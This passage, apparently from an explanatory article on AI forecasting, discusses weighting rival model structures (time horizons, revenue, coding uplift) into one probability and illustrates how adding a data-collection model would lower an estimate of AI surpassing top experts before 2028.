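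Naam's objection applies most strongly to forecasts that rely on time horizons. Coding uplift concerns real work, so the August change answers part of the objection, though the best uplift figures are employees' estimates of their own speed. AI could also provide a large uplift despite short horizons on real tasks, if people give it many small pieces of a long job.

### Several structures in one forecast

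A forecast that allows for rival structures gives each one a weight and adds up the results:

P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + …

where P₁(t) is the probability of reaching the milestone by date t according to the first structure, and the weights add up to 1. Since August 2026 each of the three forecasters has done this with time horizons, revenue and uplift. Uplift gets the most weight, because they find it clearest what level would mean full automation.

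Weighting three methods improves on choosing between an exponential and a superexponential curve, but it covers only one step. All three methods estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding, and that estimate then goes into the same equations for takeoff. The forecasters also consulted other people's work, including a small model of Davidson's, but the weighted forecast does not include the disagreements between the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and Davidson about what drives progress after full automation.

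Including models with different structures could make a large difference to a forecast. The forecasters' November estimate was a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Suppose that a model in which AI first has to collect data in other fields puts that chance at 5%. Giving the two equal weight would produce a combined probability of 20% to 35%. The equal weights and the 5% are only illustrative, but refining the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could not substitute for including such models.
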